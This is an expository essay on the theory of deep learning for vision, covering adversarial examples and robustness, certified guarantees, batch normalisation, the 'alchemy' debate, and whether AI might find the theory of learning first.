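The experiment separates how well a network fits photographs from how closely it matches human perception, which ordinary test accuracy cannot do. People chose the labels by looking at ears and antlers, but in photographs the faint patterns appear along with the antlers. Training only reduces the loss, so it does not favour antlers over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. Different networks can therefore learn the same faint patterns, which also explains why an attack designed for one network often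 fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered pictures, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that learned most from those pictures.

These results count against the view that networks succeed by seeing as people do. They less clearly favor either the structural or the empirical view, because the patterns are a real regularity in photographs, but training a network is so far the only way to find them.

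### Flaws that belong to one network

Some adversarial examples do not use such patterns. Preetum Nakkiran showed this in 2019, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the test in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They first reproduced the central experiment on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. Then they altered pictures to fool one network without changing the answers of other networks of the same design. Training on these pictures gave accuracies of 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about as good as guessing.

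These alterations were also fragile. After a small crop, rotation or change of colour, the attacked network returned to the original label for about 86 per cent of the pictures, whereas it kept the wrong label for 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples.

Crawford and colleagues call a successful attack on one network a bug if it barely affects other networks' answers. Bugs are common only when the changes to the image are very small. They made up about 40 per cent of successful attacks on an ordinary network when changes were limited to 3/255, but 0.2 per cent at the usual limit of 8/255. The explanation of Ilyas and colleagues therefore covers nearly all successful attacks at the usual limit, at least for the networks and attack method in this study.

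It is also unclear how meaningful the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they are much less useful to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some patterns are accidents of a dataset while others look meaningless alone but are small parts of something meaningful, and that many non-robust features are closer to what people see than they appear. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the possibility that people ignore the patterns only because human eyes are not sharp enough to see them, and considers whether we would use them if we could.

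### What the theorems assume

Some theorists attribute adversarial examples to the large number of input dimensions. Suppose each input is a list of d random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs. A classical theorem implies that at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, whatever the classifier and however large d is. A typical input has a length of about √d, which is 55 for d = 3,072, so changing an input by about 4 per cent of its length is often enough to cause an error.

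Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved similar results in 2019 for other distributions, provided that the inputs of a class are not too concentrated. Photographs probably don't meet this condition. If CIFAR-10 pictures vary along only 13 to 26 dimensions, as Pope and colleagues estimated, they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the theorems guarantee very little about them.

Ilyas and colleagues base their theory on how unevenly data vary. In their model, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. A classifier gives a direction more weight when the data vary little along it, so even a tiny difference between the classes in that direction can be decisive, and an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change. They prove that, for a given total variance, such a classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in all directions. Photographs vary very unequally, with much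 more variation in coarse patterns than in fine ones. But photographs of dogs and cats do not form two separate clouds of pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2018 how accuracy and robustness can conflict. In one example of their setting, one number in each input matches the label, +1 or −1, 95 per cent of the time. Another 10,000 numbers each lean towards the label by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of these weak numbers averages 300 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so it gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can change each number by 0.06 can reverse each weak number's average, which cuts the sum's accuracy to 0.1 per cent. The strong number alone still gives the right label 95 per cent of the time. They proved that, in this case, any classifier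 with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy gets at most 19 per cent right under attack.

The proof assumes that the strong clue is imperfect and that the best information is spread thinly over many weak ones. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training does not find it. So the proof does not settle whether photographs force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Among existing networks, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that on ImageNet, robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary networks of the same design.

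### What mathematicians can guarantee

A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. One entry on RobustBench first scored 75.28 per cent on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and a stronger attack cut that to 73.10. A certified guarantee covers unknown attacks too, because it is a proof that no change within the limit can alter the network's answer for a given picture.

One kind of proof calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take if every pixel could change by any amount within the limit. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within the limit can succeed. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method works only for networks trained to keep them narrow, and this training makes the networks much less accurate. A 2020 network listed on RobustBench labels only 44.73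 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without any attack, and has such a guarantee at a limit of 8/255 for 32.24 per cent. By 2024, better training methods had raised the guaranteed share only to about 35 per cent.

Researchers have guaranteed more on ImageNet by another method, but only against much smaller changes. In randomised smoothing, a network classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added, and the most common answer wins. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if a share p of all noisy copies gets the same answer, then no change shorter than

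σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. If σ is 0.5 and 84 per cent of the copies agree, the guaranteed length is about 0.5.

Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct classification of 49 per cent of ImageNet test images under any change shorter than 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. But changing all 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture by 4/255 produces a change of length 6.1. A guarantee at 0.5 covers changes of 4/255 to only about 1,000 of the numbers. Like a bound on the error for new images, such a proof certifies a network without explaining why it recognises anything.

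### Training against attacks

The most successful defence is adversarial training, which alters each training picture to fool the network and then adjusts the parameters so that the network labels the altered picture correctly. On RobustBench, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44.04 per cent for a network published in 2018 to 73.71 per cent for one trained by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97 per cent in 2025 using 50 million computer-generated pictures (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Their network also labelled 95.76 per cent of unaltered images correctly, more than RobustBench's ordinary network, although the best ordinary networks reach 99.5 per cent.

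The top network in Bunzel's comparison correctly classifies 62.12 per cent of ImageNet images when alterations are limited to 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) had already reported about 71 per cent for a larger network trained on roughly a billion web images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent even with unlimited data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, while their best training run used somewhat more than 10²¹.

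Three members of the team examined the 2,629 altered test images that their best network got wrong, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge. They concluded that 727 no longer matched their labels. In 39 per cent of these, most of the human judges chose the same wrong class as the network. If people would correctly classify every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling.

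The count of unreadable images is rough because it relies on only three human judges, all from the team. Those images also account for a minority of the errors. People could still read the other 1,902 misclassified images, and dropping the unreadable ones raises the network's score only from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

Resisting attacks does not make a network sort pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust networks confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "golden retriever". Ten people chose between the two labels for each picture. Each of the four networks in the study agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be near one half, because exactly one network in a pair agrees with any choice.

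Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer test because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with a person's choice 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The gap would be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were ones that confuse robust networks.

### Changes that anyone can see

Networks also make mistakes when the change is obvious. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported tests on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People named the shape about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained instead on ImageNet pictures repainted in various artists' styles chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The reliance on texture therefore came largely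 from the training pictures, in which texture predicts the label well. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported that a Google network with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87 per cent of the time.

Networks also lose accuracy on new test sets. They lost some when Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by repeating ImageNet's own procedure. They lost 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, for which Andrei Barbu and colleagues had people photograph household objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures and released in 2021, avoided much of this loss. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3 per cent and ResNet-101 scored 32.6. On paintings, drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, CLIP scored 88.9 per cent and ResNet-101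 scored 37.7. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues traced this improvement mainly to the variety of CLIP's training pictures. This is good evidence for test 4, since success on unusual pictures followed the range of the training data.

More data helps slowly, however. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with visible changes such as coloured masks, pasted objects, blur and changes of artistic style. They measured how often a change made a network misclassify a picture that it had got right. If x is the number of training images, this failure rate in per cent was on average

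55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀ x

The formula gives about 36 per cent for 1.2 million images and 23 per cent for 22 billion. Six people sorted masked pictures into ten classes and were right more than 93 per cent of the time, even with the heaviest masks. Training a network on masked pictures made it robust to masks of other shapes but not of other colours.

### More combinations than any dataset holds

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, argued that no dataset could be broad enough. If a graphics program draws a single object using 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture, and each setting has 1,000 possible values, it can produce 10³⁹ different pictures of that object. Yuille and Liu estimated that a person sees about 10⁹ images a year. They described a sofa detector whose precision ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint, and a network that mistook a monkey for a human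 after someone pasted a guitar into the picture. They thought existing networks were unlikely to cope, and recommended models that explicitly build scenes out of parts.

A shorter version in The Gradient, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, contrasts Newton's laws, which have very few free parameters, with Ptolemy's model of the solar system, which predicted the planets' motions accurately but needed a lot of data to set its details. The article favors a theory of images like Newton's and likens deep networks to Ptolemy's model.

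The 10³⁹ combinations are an example of the curse of dimensionality. A network cannot see them all, but that doesn't prove it needs to. If each of the 13 settings affected a picture separately, a network could learn them one at a time, perhaps from 13 × 1,000 examples. Yuille and Liu left open whether networks can learn to separate properties in this way.

Their broader forecast has fared badly. They observed that most networks could do only one task, but a single general-purpose model can now read documents, interpret charts and answer questions about photographs. They also cited CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out programs, as a task on which networks did much worse than models built from parts. In 2024, Andreas Plesner and colleagues solved all the photograph puzzles in Google's reCAPTCHAv2 with an ordinary type of network.

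More data alone would not be enough. By the formula of Zimmerli and colleagues, lowering the average failure rate to 7 per cent by adding data would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ images. The largest version of DINOv2 already fails only 10.3 per cent of the time, with a training set less than a hundredth the size of the largest ones, because the network is large and its makers chose the images carefully. Across the study, a tenfold increase in network size went with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the failure rate, about four times the drop for a tenfold increase in data.

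## How did engineers get so far without a theory, and does the gap matter?

A larger network and carefully chosen training images made DINOv2 more reliable. Neither change came from a theorem, and most progress in machine vision has come the same way. *Guest Editorial for Part 1 of the Special Issue* (Balzano, Bruna Estrach and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change across signal processing, the branch of engineering that extracts information from noisy measurements. Engineers in that field used to start from a known mathematical model of the signal, such as the harmonics of a musical instrument, but now they start from a large collection of data.

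### A public score and many small changes

In a 2017 lecture, *Deep Learning Challenge*, Donoho, Monajemi and Papyan describe how researchers make progress without a model. Someone publishes a set of labelled examples, and competitors use it to build programs that predict the labels. A referee scores each program automatically on test examples the competitors have never seen. American defence agencies paid for many such contests from the 1980s on, and the ImageNet competition used the same format.

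Each competitor keeps a local copy of the data and the scoring rule, tries a family of small changes to a model, scores every version and submits the best. As Donoho and colleagues put it, "Researchers who tweak more often, win more often." They say that the main ingredients of deep learning were already 25 to 30 years old, and that cheaper computing then let thousands of researchers build networks, take them apart and rebuild them.

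The statistician Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits the speed of progress to researchers sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing for a public score. When all three are free and immediate, a researcher can reproduce a rival's result within minutes and start changing it. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility and argues that progress slows if any of the three is missing. The million-dollar Netflix contest of 2009 had shared data and a score, but competitors did not generally share their code, so others could not build on it. When researchers share data and code but have no contest, they have no agreed number to improve.

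Donoho thinks these habits matter more than deep networks do. He argues that more mathematically coherent designs could have produced the same jump in accuracy as AlexNet in 2012, and that similar investment would then have improved those designs instead. The scattering network with a learned dictionary did beat AlexNet, but only seven years later. We can't test whether later versions of it would have kept up with deep networks, and the best scattering networks are still much less accurate than the best trained networks.

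If researchers working this way try enough changes on the same test images, some will score well by luck. Suppose they had fixed a million networks in advance and scored them all on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. By the classical bound on error, with 95 per cent confidence, every network's true error would be within about 1.3 percentage points of its measured error. In practice each change builds on earlier scores, so the danger is greater. But when Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected their new ImageNet test set, the networks that had done best on the old one were still generally the best, although all of them lost accuracy, so most of the gains were real.

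### Batch normalisation

In 2015 two Google researchers introduced a change that nearly everyone kept. Ioffe and Szegedy, in *Batch Normalization* (2015), took the values that a unit produces for one batch of training images, found their mean μ and standard deviation s, and replaced each value x with

γ(x − μ)/s + β

Training sets the scale γ and shift β, so a layer can undo the normalisation if that lowers the loss. If a unit gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images, the normalised values before γ and β are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the earlier layers change so that the unit gives 20, 40, 60 and 80, the normalised values stay the same. After training, the network uses fixed averages in place of the batch mean μ and standard deviation s, so its output for one image does not depend on the others in the batch.

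An image classifier with this change matched the original's accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Several such networks combined reached a top-5 error of 4.8 per cent on ImageNet, one of the first results below the human error rate of 5.1 per cent.

Ioffe and Szegedy also proposed an explanation. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, and those outputs change at every training step, so the layer has to keep readjusting. They called this internal covariate shift and expected that fixing the mean and variance would reduce it. But the idea was vague, and *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that the explanation is hard to falsify without a precise definition.

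In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalisation helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without normalisation. The normalised network classified 83 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 80 per cent for the other. With data augmentation, the figures were 92 and 88 per cent. They then added random noise after each normalisation step, changing the noise's mean and spread at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised one. The same noise stopped a network without normalisation from training.

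They also measured the shift directly by comparing each layer's gradient before and after the earlier layers were updated. Normalisation should have brought the two gradients closer together, but they were as far apart as they were without it, or farther.

Santurkar and colleagues suggested instead that normalisation makes the loss smoother, so gradient descent can take larger steps without becoming unstable. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less along the direction of a step with normalisation than without it. They also proved that adding a normalising layer improves bounds on how steeply the loss changes. The proof covers one added layer at one moment in training, with γ and β held fixed, so it does not show that training will end at a better network.

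Other researchers preferred other explanations. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) stresses that normalisation separates the length of a unit's weights from their direction, so training can adjust each on its own. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still listed normalisation layers among the features they hoped a solvable model of deep networks would explain. Engineers have kept using batch normalisation, and most transformers use a related method that normalises each example separately.

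The wrong explanation for batch normalisation did not hurt the method, because its public score depended only on accuracy. But it could have misled anyone who tried to improve the method. If batch normalisation worked by steadying the inputs to each layer, engineers should have looked for methods that steadied them more. Santurkar and colleagues tried three simpler normalisations that controlled the inputs less, and these worked about as well.

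### Brute force and alchemy

Vladimir Vapnik, the V in "VC dimension", thought that a field working this way was missing its purpose. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* reports his remarks at a 2015 conference in Berlin. Borrowing Einstein's image of God, Vapnik said that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not. The devil, he said, had always appeared to him as brute force. He acknowledged that deep learning solved practical problems impressively but saw brute force in it and in big data. He compared studying machine learning to building a Stradivarius and engineering to playing one, because a violinist can make beautiful music without understanding the instrument. He and another speaker, Nathan Intrator, also pointed out that a baby does not need billions of labelled examples.

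Zachary Lipton, the deep learning researcher who wrote the report, answered that when there is enough data to check a method reliably, researchers can use any method that passes, and that far more methods may pass than theorists can guarantee from first principles. An audience member asked Vapnik whether evolution, which presumably produced human intelligence, was also brute force, and he declined to guess. His point about babies is now somewhat weaker, because networks such as DINOv2 learn good representations without labels, although they still need far more pictures than a child sees labelled.

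The best-known exchange took place in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a prize at NIPS, the field's main conference, for an older paper on a method with a clear mathematical basis. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes this to mean that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that nobody understood. The writer, who teaches cryptography, often calls cryptography before Claude Shannon alchemy too, and notes that alchemists apparently made many useful discoveries.

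Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, called Ali Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* argues that useful devices have nearly always come before their theory: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. LeCun wrote that theorists study simple things until a complicated one becomes important. He considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous because he believed it had led researchers to abandon neural networks, which worked but had no guarantee of convergence, for more than ten years. He compared keeping to methods with a theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He told Rahimi to work on the theory instead of complaining.

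In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht write that rigour mainly means "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments of the kind physicists run, and complained that in machine learning "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks. They had not asked anyone to give up methods that lacked proofs, and they did not want the field to invent less. Rahimi had also meant to say how much they admired batch normalisation, but left it out because he was nervous.

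Batch normalisation supports both LeCun's side and that of Rahimi and Recht. As LeCun would expect, the method came first and worked without a correct explanation. But the wrong explanation lasted three years, until the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi and Recht had asked for exposed it. Santurkar and colleagues published that experiment five months after the talk and thanked Rahimi and Recht for their comments.

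*An Addendum to Alchemy* also argues that engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, so an optimiser that reduces training error faster can produce a network that does worse on new data. On this account, gradient descent works well because people have kept the designs that suit it, not because it is inherently better at learning than other methods. A theorist who studies only the training method or only the architecture may therefore miss a cause that lies in the match between them. Trial and error probably also favoured designs that suit photographs, but the code for a network is too short to hold many facts about photographs.

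### A field that lost to learned networks

For decades, removing noise from pictures was a showcase for mathematics. Researchers wrote thousands of papers on it, using differential equations, wavelets and sparse representations, which describe a picture as a sum of a few patterns from a fixed list. In 2012, Harold Burger, Christian Schuler and Stefan Harmeling trained a network to recover a large set of clean pictures from copies to which they had added noise. Michael Elad, an image-processing researcher, recalls in *Deep, Deep Trouble* (2017) that the network beat every known method.

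Elad writes that a company that wants clean pictures should be satisfied with getting them, but that good pictures were only a small part of what the scientists were after. They built models of images to find out what images are like. He describes his colleagues' feelings as a mixture of "disgust and envy" and admits that he changes his own mind daily. He found some of the new results elegant, such as networks that repaint a photograph in an artist's style, a task nobody had known how to formulate. He let deep learning influence his group's work but kept looking for ideas he could understand, and said time would tell whether this was possible.

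Elad's group soon tried to join the two approaches. *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning via Sparse Representations* (Papyan, Romano and colleagues, 2018) connects convolutional networks with a multilayer sparse model. However, learned methods now remove noise better than the older approach. Elad, Kawar and Vaksman wrote in *Image Denoising* (2023) that learned methods left "no competitive room for the classical alternatives".

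Three decades of short descriptions of pictures led to worse denoisers than training did, which is the long run of failures that test 5 requires. The comparison is not quite fair, because many of the classical methods used no training images. Pictures may still have a short description. A network trained on random shapes with the right statistics removes noise nearly as well as one trained on photographs, so part of the information about pictures that a denoiser needs is simple to state, even if the trained denoiser is not. Trained denoisers have also given theorists a new way to pursue Elad's original aim. Studying them showed that their locality follows from the statistics of photographs, which is a fact about images.

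### Where the gap costs something

The missing theory matters little when mistakes do little harm and are frequent enough to measure. A company that sorts holiday pictures can test its network on a few thousand of them, and the test gives a tighter guarantee of accuracy than any theorem about networks has so far.

Rare mistakes are harder to measure, because a test set may not contain any. If a network makes no errors on n random test images, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. A network with a perfect score on 10,000 images could therefore still make about 3 errors in every 10,000. To show that a system fails less than once in a million times, engineers need about 3 million tests without a failure. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. About 1.09 people were dying per 100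 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the software changes, and it is informative only if the test roads resemble those where people will use the cars.

Many theories of generalisation would not help engineers prevent rare failures. They put an upper limit on the average error on new images from the same source, which a test already measures, but engineers need to know which inputs cause the failures. SIAM News (2018) notes that nobody can reliably tell when and why networks will make mistakes, and that a single mistake can have very serious consequences in medical imaging. Certified robustness rules out some failures in advance, but only for tiny changes to a given picture.

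Medical scanners often record too little to determine a picture completely, and a network can fill in the rest. In 2020, Vegard Antun and colleagues tested such networks. According to the abstract, reposted by the podcast Talking Machines, changes too small to notice could produce severe false details, and a small real change, such as a tumour, might not appear in the picture. Taking more measurements sometimes made the result worse. They proposed a better test, with software that researchers and regulators can use to look for these faults before patients depend on a network. So even in medicine, experiments can reduce the harm done by a missing theory, provided someone knows what to look for.

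The gap matters in a third way when engineers can afford only one full-sized training run, because they can't make many small changes and keep the best. If a run costs 100 million dollars, trying 100 settings costs 10 billion. On a model that needs a thousandth of the computation, the same trials cost 10 million, and the theory of learning-rate transfer lets engineers carry one important setting over to the large model. Simon and colleagues also point to experimental laws that relate a model's error to its size and data, which help engineers divide a budget between the two.

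Elsewhere, theory has helped engineers less. Telgarsky, who proved some of the main theorems about depth, says current theory of depth gives "no practical guidance". In *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)*, on the blog Under the Assumptions, a theorist starting a research group in 2026 writes that people often ask whether theory has contributed anything to practice. The theorist plans to discuss cases where theory seems to have guided engineers, and others where it mostly organised what they already knew.

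### Will AI find the theory first?

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. If AI systems can settle such a question, people may wonder why theorists should spend years on deep learning.

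AI systems have begun to help with the theory of learning too. GPT-5 is a co-author of Poggio's 2025 paper on compositional sparsity, and Telgarsky thanks three AI models alongside a dozen human colleagues in a talk on the field's open problems. But Poggio's paper extends an idea he had worked on since 2016, and it concerns what networks can represent, which was never the hardest part to explain.

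Everybody agreed on the question in the matrix problem, although nobody knew the answer in advance and many researchers had guessed wrong, and a computer can check a proof. Perception has no such agreed question, and that difference matters more than difficulty. Nobody can prove that "gradient descent learns to recognise dogs" because "dogs" has no mathematical definition, so a theorem would have to replace the word with some measurable property of pictures and labels. The theorems proved so far mostly failed to explain recognition because they made the wrong assumptions, and seldom because the proofs were too hard.

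Telgarsky suggests that theorists could assume, before anyone has proved it, that gradient descent finds in a reasonable time a function with a low loss and a low value of some measure of complexity. They could then work out what follows. Computer scientists already build on unproved assumptions of this kind, and cryptography became a science partly because cryptographers stated exactly which problems they assume to be hard. For deep networks, though, nobody knows which measure of complexity the assumption should use. Simon and colleagues list the length of the shortest program, the size of the smallest circuit and the size of the weights as candidates, but do not choose among them.

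Faster proofs could help researchers choose assumptions. If an AI system can derive the consequences of an assumption in an afternoon, researchers can try many assumptions, compare each prediction with trained networks and keep the ones that predict best. Theorists would then work much as engineers do, scoring each assumption by how accurate its predictions are on new networks. AI systems could also propose assumptions, since the score would not depend on who thought of them.

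Simon and colleagues give three answers to the objection that AI could do this work. First, theory is already useful, so work done now will have an effect before any AI system could finish the job. Second, they think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and they expect breakthroughs from human experts who use AI. Third, if people want AI to be safe, some of them must be able to oversee it, and a theory that humans can read would give them "a foot in the door".

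The matrix proof came seven months after they wrote this, and it weakens their second point, at least for questions that someone has already stated exactly. Their third point holds whoever finds the theory, provided people can understand it. A proof that a computer accepts but no person can follow would establish that a network works, but it would not help the people responsible for a scanner or a car predict which images the network will get wrong.
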